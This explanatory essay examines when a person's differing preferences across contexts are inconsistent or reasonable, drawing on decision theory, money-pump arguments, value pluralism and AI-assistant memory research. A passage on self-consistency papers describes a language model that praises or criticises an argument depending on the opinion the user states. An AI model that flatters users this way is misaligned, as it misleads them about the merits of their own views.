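# When a Person's Preferences Differ Between Situations: Inconsistency or Sensitivity to Context

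## Preferences, contexts and the possible explanations of a difference

A person's preference between two options is context-dependent if it changes from one situation to another while the description of the options stays the same. Most people have many such preferences. Someone may drink coffee in the morning but refuse it at night, or haggle over a used car but tip generously at dinner. These differences matter in economics, which usually explains a person's choices by a single ranking of the options, and in moral philosophy, where some theories tie a person's welfare to getting what she prefers. They have also become a practical matter for AI assistants that keep a record of what a user likes, because the recorded preferences often conflict. In each case someone has to judge whether the difference is a mistake to correct or a reasonable response to a different situation.

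The running example is Ruth, an invented user who has an AI assistant edit her work reports and her letters to family. She wants blunt comments on the reports, such as "cut this" or "that figure is wrong," but only light edits to the letters, and it annoys her when the assistant marks a sentence to her aunt as wordy. Her attitude to risk also varies. She pays 90 dollars to fully insure her 800-dollar phone for a year, though the chance that she loses or breaks it in that time is one in twenty, which makes the average loss 40 dollars. Yet she keeps 10,000 dollars of savings in a few technology shares that could lose a third of their value by spring.

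### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, so "Ruth prefers gentle edits to blunt ones" states a preference but "Ruth likes gentle edits" does not. A choice is an action, and people can have preferences between things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win. Choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who chooses a university course acts on her beliefs about where it leads as well as on what she values.

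The context is everything about a choice situation other than the options as described. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) include the menu (the set of options on offer) and allow for other features, such as a default option, background music, the temperature of the room, or whether the person is sober. A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses A over B in one context and B over A in another. Ruth's edits are a reversal if "blunt edit" and "gentle edit" count as the same two options for both Monday's report and Sunday's letter.

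A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as wording or order, that doesn't change what is on offer. The term goes back to *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), which showed that preferences can reverse when the same problem is worded differently. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, give as examples the order of candidates on a ballot and the item that an online shop marks as the default. They also warn against applying the idea too widely. If a matchmaker picks a different man for a different woman, the woman is not a frame, because the match itself is a different outcome. In Ruth's case, a ticked box for phone insurance at the checkout is a frame, but the aunt who will read the letter is not.

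### Two rules of coherence

Preferences are coherent when they fit together according to formal rules. The best-known rule is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example that breaks this rule. A buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer, box 2 to box 3 because its green ball is nicer, and box 3 to box 1 because its blue ball is nicer. In each comparison, she notices no other difference. Each preference has a sensible reason, but together they form a cycle, so whichever box she takes, she prefers another.

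The other rule is that if someone chooses an option from a menu, she should still choose it after other options are removed. Losing something she was not going to take should make no difference. Suppose a man picks the apple from an apple, a banana and a coconut, but picks the banana when the coconut is gone. Dietrich and List point out that no ranking of the fruits fits both choices. The first choice requires the apple to rank at least as high as the other two, so it should also be among his choices from the smaller menu.

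The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a well-known case that is awkward for the rule. Erna, a dinner guest, may take an apple, an orange or nothing, and she takes the apple. Without the orange, the apple would be the last piece of fruit in the basket, so she would politely take nothing. If "an apple" fully describes what she turned down, she has broken the rule just as the man with the banana did. A separate section discusses how finely options should be described.

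### A difference that breaks no rule

Many differences between contexts do not break these rules. *CP-nets* (2011), a paper on representing conditional preferences in a computer, describes a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. The preference between the wines reverses with the soup, but the four possible dinners still form a ranking with no circle in it, from best to worst: fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, vegetable soup with white.

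Ruth's edits work the same way. She prefers blunt edits for a report and gentle edits for a letter, and one ranking of all four combinations can consistently include both preferences. Her purchases of insurance and shares do not violate transitivity or the menu rule either, since neither purchase reverses a choice between the same two things. They are inconsistent only if we also assume that a person has the same attitude to risk in every situation.

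One way to describe this pattern is to say that Ruth's preference between blunt and gentle edits changes with the context. Another is to include the relevant part of the context in the options ("a blunt edit of a family letter") and say that her preferences never change. Dietrich and List show that both descriptions can fit the same choices, and choosing between them does not settle whether she is being reasonable.

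### Five explanations

The assistant might have only a record of Ruth's choices: she accepted blunt edits on Monday and gentle ones on Sunday, bought insurance in March, and had held shares since long before then. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that one cannot tell whether a person is consistent from her choices alone, without referring to something outside them, such as her aims or values. Five different explanations would fit Ruth's record.

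A person's preferences may differ between two situations because the options differ in something she cares about. She may want blunt comments on a report because they save her from embarrassment in front of a client, but not on a letter to her aunt, where they would take out the voice her aunt knows. Purchases can be ambiguous in the same way. *HabitusMem* (2026) notes that a present chosen for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste.

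Her beliefs may also differ between the two situations. A person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may drop the preference once she stops believing that, even if she values her teeth as much as before. Suppose Ruth has already broken two phones and puts the chance of losing this one at one in six. By her estimate the average loss is then about 133 dollars, so cover at 90 is a bargain even for someone with no special dislike of risk. Suppose she also thinks the shares will recover from any fall before she needs the money. Her apparent caution about the phone and boldness about the shares may then come from her different forecasts.

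Ruth may also have made a mistake. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) judge mistakes against a ranking of the options by the goals and values to which the person is committed. Choices can depart from this ranking through a failure of judgement, as when Ruth buys the cover because she misread 90 dollars as the price for two years. They can also depart from it through a failure of self-control, as when she has decided to sell half the shares but cannot bring herself to do it while the price is rising. Many writers call what she would prefer without such errors her true preference, though whether there always is one is disputed.

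An outsider can easily confuse these explanations. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), an early attempt to have software infer what people want from flawed behaviour, considers a diner who seems to like a vegetarian café best but goes somewhere else. He may have given in to temptation or wrongly believed that the café was closed, or he may like the other place more than his earlier visits suggested.

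Ruth may also have no settled preference. She writes a speech for a colleague's retirement, half work and half personal, and takes blunt edits on one draft and gentle ones on the next because she has no view on which is better. This is different from finding the two equally good, and McKenzie and colleagues describe how to tell the difference by slightly improving one option. If Ruth were exactly indifferent, she would choose the blunt edits if they arrived ten minutes sooner. If she still cannot say, she lacks a preference, at least for now. If the assistant presses her, she may produce an answer on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which psychologists call a constructed preference.

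Finally, Ruth may have changed her mind. She bought the shares at 27 and the insurance at 34. If she would not buy those shares today and has never got round to selling them, her holdings reflect her preferences at different times rather than in different contexts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists adaptation, drift, learning, reflection and deliberate will among the ways in which preferences change. Learning is close to a difference in beliefs. Drift is harder to classify, because the later preference need not be any better informed than the earlier one.

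The explanations can also hold together. Ruth might have a good reason to insure the phone and still have misread the price.

### What an assistant does with each explanation

If the options differ in something Ruth cares about, the assistant should keep the difference and store the kind of document with each preference: blunt for reports, gentle for letters. If the difference comes from her beliefs, the assistant should keep it and record the belief too, because her reason for buying the insurance disappears once she learns that her new phone survives most falls. But if she bought the insurance because of a misreading, and the assistant records it as a taste and renews it every year, she pays 50 dollars a year more than the average loss at odds of one in twenty, without learning that she might want to reconsider.

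When the difference is a mistake, it should be smoothed by applying one preference in both contexts. That should be the preference she would endorse on reflection, which may be neither of the two in the record. Smoothing a difference that she meant does harm in both contexts, because moderately firm comments would be too soft to stop a wrong figure in a report and too harsh for a letter to an aunt. If Ruth sends ten reports for every letter, a system that estimates one preference from all her data (pooling, discussed in a later section) will edit the letters like reports. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure as treating a preference as a rule that holds everywhere. *To Memories and Beyond* (2026) calls a related fault "preference flattening", in which long-held habits and passing remarks enter a system's memory with equal weight.

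A wrong conclusion can do more harm when money is involved. An assistant might conclude from Ruth's phone insurance that she is cautious and steer her out of her shares, or conclude from her shares that she is bold and let the insurance lapse. She may not learn why. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) observes that when the belief that decided a choice is stored in the assistant's memory, the user does not see the reason for the choice made on her behalf.

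Asking the user is often the safe course when the assistant cannot tell which explanation holds. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on home assistants that act unprompted, suggests that an assistant that lacks the general preference ask what the user usually wants. If it lacks only a fact about the present situation, it can ask about that, such as whether a speech is for the office or for friends. Because questions interrupt people, the paper proposes that users could set a limit on them. If Ruth has no settled preference, more questions will not uncover one, and the assistant may record an answer she made up to end the questioning as a lasting preference. For such cases, *Vision* suggests that the assistant choose the option that is easiest to undo, or rotate among acceptable ones, and ask only when the answer matters a good deal.

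If Ruth has changed her mind, the assistant should replace her old preference with the new one, or it will keep acting on a preference she no longer holds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same worry in general terms, that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent what they are committed to over a longer time. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and update when she hasn't changed her mind. Suppose Ruth asks for gentle comments on one report because a nervous trainee drafted it, and the assistant deletes "blunt" from her profile. It then comments too gently on a wrong figure in her next report, and the report goes to a client with the figure uncorrected.

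She still preferred blunt edits, but that preference did not fit the occasion. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes whether a person still holds a preference from whether it should guide the choice at hand. Its example is a coffee drinker who takes only hand-poured single-origin coffee. At a market counter, he has just enough credit for the self-serve urn, so he needs advice about the urn. His taste has not changed, and tomorrow the assistant should recommend the pour-over again. On moral judgements, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly concludes that a system should follow some changes in a person's answers and may ignore others, and that it has to know what caused a change to tell which.

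## Arguments that preferences and values should be coherent

The buyer who could not settle on a box of Christmas ornaments had a sensible reason for each of her preferences, even though together they formed a circle. The usual objection to cyclic preferences is that a person who has them will pay for a series of trades, each of which she welcomes, and end up with what she had at the start, minus the money she paid. Philosophers call this a money pump.

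### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a job offer in 1955. A new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at 5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at 6,000. She prefers A to B, and B to C, because each time the higher rank matters more to her than the small difference in pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh rank. The dean hints that he could swap A for C for 20 dollars, and she pays. She pays another 20 to swap C for B, and a third 20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract back but is 60 dollars poorer, and the dean is hinting at the swap for C again.

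The argument that her preferences are irrational rests on five premises:

1. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. Whenever she prefers one thing to another, she would give up something to get it, if only a cent. Otherwise she could protect herself by never paying for anything.
3. Her preferences stay the same throughout the bargaining.
4. At each offer she considers only what she can still get, and takes what she prefers.
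5. If she knows all the offers in advance and still pays for something she could have kept for free, there is something wrong with her preferences.

Ordinary tastes can produce circular preferences. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar whenever she can't taste a difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

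### What she foresees

The dean's story does not meet the condition in the last premise, because he reveals his offers one at a time. Losing money to someone who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality. Suppose instead that he announces all three trades at the start and says that her first refusal will end the meeting. She can then work backwards from the last offer (backward induction). At the third offer she would swap B for A, so accepting the second would leave her holding A and 60 dollars poorer. She would rather stop at C, only 20 dollars poorer. She therefore pays once and goes home with a contract she prefers to the one she brought, so the pump fails.

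Gustafsson accepts this and rearranges the offers. In the dean's office, the new version would go like this. The professor can pay 20 dollars now to keep A and end the meeting. If she refuses, the dean will offer her B for A. If she refuses that, he will offer her C for A. If she refuses everything, she keeps A at no cost. Working backwards, she sees that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers C to A. Refusing B would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay now would therefore get her B. She prefers A to B, even after paying 20 dollars, so she pays for the contract she already has. This time she loses money because she looks ahead. If her preferences would stay the same when the same small sum was added to every option, she would lose more than a million dollars in a longer version.

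An intermediate design, which repeats the offers she turns down, also works against people who look ahead. But it works only if she trusts herself to choose rationally even after she has chosen irrationally, which is a strong assumption. The version with the upfront payment assumes less because the rational choice at each stage ends the bargaining, so she has to trust herself to choose rationally only at stages she could reach without a mistake.

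Paying the 20 dollars may look reasonable to her, given what she expects to do later, and Gustafsson agrees that it is. He faults her preferences instead, because they are why she cannot rely on herself to turn down the later offers.

She might also defend herself by saying that she prefers A at a cost of 20 dollars to B, but does not prefer "A at a cost of 20 dollars when I could have kept it for free" to B. Then she would refuse to pay. Gustafsson replies that if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. In his theory, two outcomes are the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them, and he holds that it does so here. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on a judgement about what she may reasonably care about. Money pumps were supposed to expose a fault in the structure of someone's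 preferences, whatever she happened to care about. When preferences depend on context, whether they count as irrational depends mostly on that judgement, because redescribing the options can often make the preferences coherent.

### Shoes for the office and the beach

A person whose preferences depend on context can lose as much money as the professor. For example, a woman who lives by the beach might keep her office shoes in a station locker that costs 3 dollars to open. Each morning she pays to swap her sandals for the shoes, and each evening she pays to swap them back. She ends each day in the same sandals she started in, with 6 dollars less.

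She paid for something she could not have had without the locker, which was wearing office shoes at her desk and sandals on the sand. If someone asked her at breakfast to choose between a day in sandals for free and a day in the right shoes for each place for 6 dollars, she would pay the 6 dollars. If someone asked the professor before her meeting to choose between contract A and contract A minus 60 dollars, she would choose contract A with no loss. The difference also depends on how briefly the professor held the other two contracts, which was only a minute or so each. If she had worked under each for a year, she would have enjoyed the higher pay of one and the better title of the other, and her 60 dollars would look more like the locker fee.

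A useful test is whether the person would choose the whole sequence of trades over staying where she was if she saw it in advance. Preferences that reverse when a choice is framed differently often fail this test. Suppose Ruth accepts phone insurance at 90 dollars whenever the box is already ticked, and cancels it for a refund of 80 whenever a message tells her how much she could save. A website that alternates the ticked box and the message takes 10 dollars from her each time she goes through both. She ends with her phone uninsured, as before, and the hour of cover she had in between was not worth 10 dollars to her.

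Some people with coherent preferences also fail the test. Suppose a café owner turns up the heating to sell cold drinks. His customers would rather have had a cool room and no drink than a hot room and a drink they paid for. But refusing the drink would not have kept the room cool, so the fault is his. A failed test shows incoherent preferences only if the person could have avoided the loss by choosing differently.

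Ruth's attitudes to risk are harder to defend as coherent. She pays 90 dollars to be rid of a one-in-twenty chance of losing 800 dollars on her phone. Suppose that, as an investor, she would take on the same chance for a fee of 45 dollars, which is 5 more than the average loss. A dealer could sell her the cover for 90 dollars and then pay her 45 to take on the same risk as an investment. She would face the same chance of the same loss as before and be 45 dollars poorer. If money is all she cares about in both deals, she would have done better to refuse both. If the cover also spares her a week without a phone, she got that for her 45 dollars, and the dealer is no more a swindler than the owner of the locker. We can't tell from the two trades alone which of these is true.

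### Coherence for people who want to be steady

Even a working money pump does not show that everyone has to give up her cyclic preferences, because there may be other ways to avoid the loss. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) develops this point into a general argument. Decision theorists usually present their rules as rules of instrumental rationality, which requires people to take the best means to their ends, whatever those ends are. They also usually measure how well a person is doing by her preferences among whole outcomes. Thoma argues that the money-pump argument fails by that measure.

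The professor's case suggests why. She ends up with A and 60 dollars less. She would rather have A with the money, but her preferences run in a circle, so for every contract there is another she prefers. Her preference for A with the money therefore can't fully explain what is so bad about her outcome. The loss is obvious only because she wants money, which is a desire for one feature of an outcome rather than a preference among complete outcomes. Thoma recommends judging people's actions by such simpler desires. By that standard, paying 60 dollars for nothing is usually irrational, as it seems to be.

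But simple desires do not determine a single ranking of the contracts, and they leave the professor several ways out. She could go against her preference at the one trade that matters, or change it for the afternoon and return to her circular preferences in the evening. According to Thoma, the best argument against circular preferences treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and it applies to people who want those dispositions to be stable over time and across choice contexts. If the professor has that desire, both ways out would frustrate it, so she has a reason to avoid circular preferences. Thoma reaches the same conclusion about a central rule for choices under uncertainty, which says roughly that a preference between two gambles should not depend on what happens in circumstances outside them. For people who do not want such stability, instrumental rationality allows more than standard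 decision theory does.

On this view, a person who wants her 60 dollars still has a reason to keep them, but the case for coherence depends on a wish to be steady, which varies from person to person and from one part of life to another. Someone who signs a 25-year mortgage has good reason to want her future choices to fit her present ones, and so do people whose colleagues have to predict what they will decide. Few people have such a reason when they order dessert. If Ruth wants the same treatment for every report but not for her letters, Thoma's argument gives her no reason to make the two consistent.

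### A weaker standard of rational choice

Ahmed's *Rational choice* replaces the usual rules with a single test. A person's choices are irrational if some sequence of decisions could lead her to an outcome she would not have chosen at the start from all the sequence's possible outcomes. In Ahmed's notation, C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*) must hold for every sequence T, where T\* is the set of all outcomes in the sequence, C(T\*) is the set she would accept in a direct choice among them, and C\*(T) is the set her own choices may lead to.

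One example is a diner choosing between two restaurants. The first serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and the second serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. If she would pick only salad from the full list but goes to the first restaurant and orders egg, her own choice has kept her from getting what she wanted. Another example is a party guest who always takes more wine over less when she faces two amounts, but who would pick exactly one glass from all possible amounts. The host offers her a glass and, if she takes it, a second. She will end up with none or two, although she would have agreed if the host had offered beforehand to hold her to one.

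Ahmed's test is appealing because anyone who fails it can see that she has failed by her own standards. The guest wanted one glass, nothing prevented her from having one, and she did not get it. (Experiments would have to show whether real people change their choices once someone points this out.) Ahmed holds that a stricter rule lacks this advantage, because someone who breaks it can reply that she always gets something she is happy with.

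A person with cyclic preferences can avoid being exploited. Suppose that, in a choice among all the outcomes, the professor would be content with any of the three contracts and would reject only A minus 20 dollars. When the dean demands payment up front, she can refuse, reasoning that she will then get A, B or C, all of which suit her. She keeps her money without changing her preferences. Ahmed makes this argument about Alice, a trader who can make three swaps on successive mornings at a cent each. He attributes her loss to her cyclic preferences combined with a habit of comparing only the two outcomes she foresees. Gustafsson's premises commit him to a different verdict, because a professor who refuses to pay expects to end up with B and so turns down something she prefers to B. Ahmed and Gustafsson disagree about whether a person who foresees getting one of two things must choose the one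 she prefers, even if she would have been content with the other in a wider choice.

The weaker test convincingly explains one well-known puzzle. Once a week for 100 weeks, a man is offered 10,000 dollars to accept a permanent increase in pain that is too small to notice. Each time the money seems worth it, so he accepts, and after the last week he is a millionaire in constant agony. The usual rules imply that his tastes are at fault, because he prefers each step to the one before but does not want to reach the last one. Ahmed finds nothing wrong with those tastes, which most people would share. The man's mistake was to accept every week, and a rational person with the same tastes would stop at some point.

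The test still counts against some choices that vary with the menu. The man who switched from the apple to the banana once the coconut was gone fails it if the apple is the only fruit he would accept from the three. If he is offered a choice between taking the coconut and going on to choose between the apple and the banana, he will end up with the coconut or the banana, not the apple. He can pass if he would have been happy with either the apple or the banana from the full bowl.

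Ahmed also uses the test to defend a common moral judgement. Two children are about to be crushed, and you can save one or both, but you will lose your arms either way. Many people think that you may do nothing, but that it would be wrong to lose your arms and save only one child. If you could save only one, it would be permissible either to save that child or to do nothing. Whether you may save just one child therefore depends on whether you could save both. The standard rules forbid this kind of dependence, but the weaker test allows it.

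A standard this permissive allows some strange preferences. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would pay for an anaesthetic for an operation on a Monday but refuse one at any price for an operation on a Tuesday, although when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone. Parfit called this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony. Ahmed replies that the lack of a reason for a pattern is not a reason to change it, and that nobody asks for a reason to prefer avocado to broccoli. That seems right about food, but it is hard to believe that a person needs no reason to prefer agony.

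### Adjusting principles and judgements

Parfit objects that the man treats two cases differently without a reason, not that he loses money. This objection is more serious when the choices affect other people. A person who believes that promises matter but breaks them to people she dislikes may never lose money by it, so the case for coherence among values cannot rest on financial loss. It usually rests on reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

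A mother might believe that she should give her two grown children equal amounts of money, but also think it right to pay 4,000 dollars for her daughter's dental surgery and give her son nothing that year. Her principle and her judgement conflict. On reflection she trusts the judgement more, so she changes the principle: she should help each child according to need. The next year her son loses his job, and her first thought is that he ought to have saved. That thought conflicts with her new principle. She can help him, or she can work out why need caused by losing a job differs from need caused by bad teeth. If she draws that distinction, she has to accept that it would also apply to her daughter if her daughter lost her job.

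The argument for doing this is that any single moral judgement may come from tiredness, affection or self-interest, and comparing it with their other judgements is the best check people have. The method allows different verdicts in different situations. The mother's final principle, for example, explains why she treats her children differently in different years. The method's weakness is that a person who starts with enough prejudices can make them fit one another. She may also achieve the fit by dropping a judgement that was right, and people who doubt that values ever fit together consider this the greater danger.

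### Whether values form a system

Those people are value pluralists, and Queloz (2025) uses their view in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* to compare values with facts. He begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things connect in a relatively simple web. If so, a language model trained on patchy and partly false text could use those connections to fill gaps and correct errors. Queloz finds this plausible in principle for facts. For example, someone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can work out that San Francisco is west of New York. A detective relies on the same kind of connection when several witnesses have agreed on a false story, because sooner or later the story contradicts something the detective knows for certain.

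Pluralists hold that there are many separate values, such as truthfulness, kindness, liberty and equality, and that some of them conflict by their nature, so that even one person with unlimited time could not fully realise them all. They also deny that these values can be weighed on a common scale or ranked in a fixed order of priority. Queloz argues that if pluralists are right, truths about what is valuable need not support one another or even be consistent.

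On the pluralist view, a conflict between values need not be a sign of error, as a conflict between beliefs about facts is. Someone who believes both that the train leaves at six and that it leaves at seven knows that she has made a mistake, and she should trust neither belief until she has found it. Someone who believes that she owes her friend both kindness and the truth about a bad novel need not have made any mistake, and Queloz holds that she can keep full confidence in both obligations. She still has to decide what to say, but pluralists do not think that her decision must be arbitrary. She can have good reasons to put truthfulness first on the day before her friend sends the book to a publisher, and kindness first at her friend's birthday dinner. These reasons depend on the context far more than a general ranking of values would. Pluralists therefore find it unsurprising that a thoughtful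 person's values seem to favor different choices in different situations.

Many philosophers would not accept this starting point. Utilitarians think that there is one basic value and that apparent conflicts can be resolved by calculating which option best promotes it. Kantians think that moral demands never conflict, so at least one of the two obligations to the friend is only apparent. Queloz does not refute either theory, but his comparison establishes that a clash between two values is not in itself evidence of error, as a clash between two factual beliefs is. Only someone who already accepts a theory like these can treat it as evidence of error. Pluralism allows truthfulness and kindness to conflict, but it does not justify telling one friend the truth and sparing another when their situations are alike in everything that matters.

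### Departures with a reason

A similar dispute has arisen over what researchers should measure and train in language models. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues (2026) criticise the common assumption that models should be morally consistent. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each one, inconsistency is sometimes both justified and desirable. They keep consistency as a norm but would let a model depart from it when recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent. They think benchmarks that reward consistency without qualification are misguided and possibly harmful.

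"Consistency" covers different demands. *VAL-Bench* (2025) takes consistent belief as a measure of a model's values, but requires consistency only within a specific context. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) uses formal logic to look for contradictions between a model's answers to moral questions. In one utilitarian example, a model first described equitable distribution as a strict obligation. In another answer, it described favouring the busiest branches of a service as possibly justifiable, even if access became somewhat less equal. Value pluralism cannot justify this contradiction, because utilitarians recognise only one basic value. But the second answer is not obviously the wrong one. A utilitarian should change her recommendation when the benefits change, and the model would have avoided the contradiction by calling equal distribution a good rule in most cases.

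In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be more consistent. Pres also co-wrote the paper defending reasonable inconsistency, and the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Pres and colleagues point out that some faults can't be seen in a single answer. If a model praises an argument when the user says she likes it and criticises it when she says she doesn't, each reply may look sensible, and only comparing them shows that the model is flattering her. They propose specifying how the answers to related questions should relate to each other. Some changes to a question, such as a change in the opinion the user mentions, should leave the answer the same. Others should change the answer in a matching way. For example, a model that learns a new fact should revise whatever contradicts it.

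Applying this scheme requires first deciding which changes are relevant, and Stenseke and colleagues must make the same decision to tell a recognisable reason from an excuse. Both papers therefore leave open whether a given difference between two situations should change what a person prefers, which is the most important question about context-dependent preferences.

The requirements of justification and openness apply well to people who decide things for others, such as judges, teachers and managers, but poorly to private tastes. Ruth owes nobody an explanation for wanting gentle edits on a letter to her aunt. People also have reasons for unequal treatment that a widely used model lacks. A mother may do more for her own children than for a stranger's, but a model that serves millions of users has no family among them. Openness is more urgent for the model because its users rarely see one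 another's answers, whereas people in a small office soon notice when the manager forgives lateness in only some of them.

### Exceptions that serve the person who makes them

The strongest worry about permitting exceptions is that people will make them in their own favour. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) gives the example of a person who says minimising harm matters most in morality but firmly opposes gun control. A listener might reasonably call him a hypocrite, since gun control is meant to prevent harm.

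He may answer that gun control does not reduce harm, in which case he disagrees with his listener about a fact. Or he may answer that he also values liberty, in which case he overstated his principle and should correct it. If he has no answer, the listener may start to suspect that he likes guns and cares about harm only when he gives up nothing to prevent it.

An employer can hide the same kind of bias from himself. When candidates from his old university apply, he stresses their potential, and when others apply, he stresses their lack of experience. Potential and experience are both good reasons to hire someone, so no single decision looks unfair. As with the flattering model, the bias appears only when someone compares the decisions. A pluralist employer is especially hard to catch, because he can truthfully say that he values both qualities and that there is no fixed rule for weighing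 them.

Asking him for a reason will not always help, since people are good at finding reasons afterwards. Queloz mentions the astronomers who kept Ptolemy's model of the planets consistent with their observations by adding more and more small circles to the orbits. A person can likewise protect a principle by adding a qualification for every awkward case. Asking whether he applies the exception when it goes against him reveals more. If potential outweighs experience for junior posts, it should also do so for a candidate from a university he dislikes. It also helps if he states the exception before he knows whom it will benefit.

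The same question can come up for Ruth at work. How she likes her own letters and reports edited is her own business. But if she marks one trainee's reports bluntly and another's gently, either trainee may ask why, and she will need a more specific answer than "it depends on the context."

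## When a change of context changes the option

Ruth could tell her trainees that she has not treated like cases differently, because their cases are not alike. Philosophers defend people with circular preferences in the same way, by arguing that the preferences look circular only because someone has given two different options the same description. Individuation means deciding how finely to describe options, and so when two count as the same. It has to come before any test of coherence, because transitivity and the menu rule both compare choices that involve the same option.

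### Maurice and the mountains

The standard example is in the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice chooses between holidays two at a time. He chooses Rome over mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and staying at home over Rome because cities bore him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. Choosing Rome over mountaineering does not trouble him, because he thinks of Rome as cultured.

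So he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) grants that Maurice's explanation makes sense and that it is hard to call him irrational. The pattern is easy to reproduce because it only requires a person to care about at least two things, one of which matters in some pairs of options and not in others, as cowardice does here.

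The usual way to remove the circle is to split "staying at home" into two outcomes. If the alternative was Rome, Maurice stays at home and is no coward. If the alternative was mountaineering, he stays at home and is one. His three choices then become:

1. home without cowardice over Rome;
2. Rome over mountaineering;
3. mountaineering over home with cowardice.

Together, the three preferences form a ranking from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice. No outcome appears twice, so there is no circle. The ranking also determines what Maurice chooses when all three holidays are available, which the circle left open. Staying home would then be cowardly, because it would mean turning down mountaineering, so he goes to Rome.

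### The emptiness problem

Filipović's second character, Herb, is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and wants only a high return. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat.

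Herb can use Maurice's defence. He can split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which he ranks first, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which he ranks last. This removes the circle from his preferences. But he wanted only the return, and a Fiat share earns the same whichever company he turned down.

The same trick works for every pattern of choice. Dietrich and List show this by replacing each option x with a pair (x, K), where K is the context in which x is offered. Each pair occurs in only one context, so choices from different contexts never involve the same option and cannot conflict. The choices of the man who picked the apple from three fruits and then the banana from two become coherent, because "an apple beside a coconut" was not on the second menu. If any difference may be used to count options as distinct, no pattern of choice is incoherent. Broome calls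 this the emptiness problem.

This problem is most serious for followers of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans hold that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, not single preferences. If splitting makes every combination acceptable, they cannot criticise any preferences as irrational. Broome concludes that they must either accept that any preferences are rational or stop being Humeans.

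### Which differences may split an option

Broome's own answer is to limit the splitting by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Gustafsson used a rule of this kind to stop the professor from avoiding the dean's upfront payment by redescribing the outcomes. A second version of this limit lets people split outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between the resulting outcomes when no justifier separates them.

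The two versions have the same effect. Suppose cowardice were no reason to prefer one evening at home to another. On the first version, staying home with cowardice and staying home without it are the same outcome, so Maurice's preferences are circular again. On the second, they are different outcomes, but he must be indifferent between them. Since he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, he must then prefer home with cowardice to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering, so he is still incoherent.

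In Broome's theory, a justifier is a fact that changes how good an outcome is. If staying at home really would be cowardly, the cowardice makes it worse, so Maurice may count it as a different outcome from staying at home when that isn't cowardly. By the same rule, in Ruth's two trades with the dealer, a week without a phone would make a loss on the phone a different outcome from an equal loss on an investment, but a different company name on the paperwork would not.

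Other cases are harder. Filipović changes Maurice's reason for preferring mountaineering to home. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for doing so after turning down a trip to them. Whether feeling silly makes the evening worse in the relevant sense depends on whether it is reasonable for him to mind, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen should not, since a particular alternative causes the unpleasant feeling in both cases. Broome would therefore need a list of the feelings that rationality permits.

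This changes the theory substantially. Formal rules of coherence were attractive partly because people with very different values could use them to check one another's reasoning. A miser and a monk could agree that a third person's preferences were circular. Under Broome's rule, they first have to agree on what is worth caring about. Filipović also asks what Maurice would gain in practice by being rational, if he really minds feeling silly and being rational means giving up the alternative he values more.

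### Replies from the Humean side

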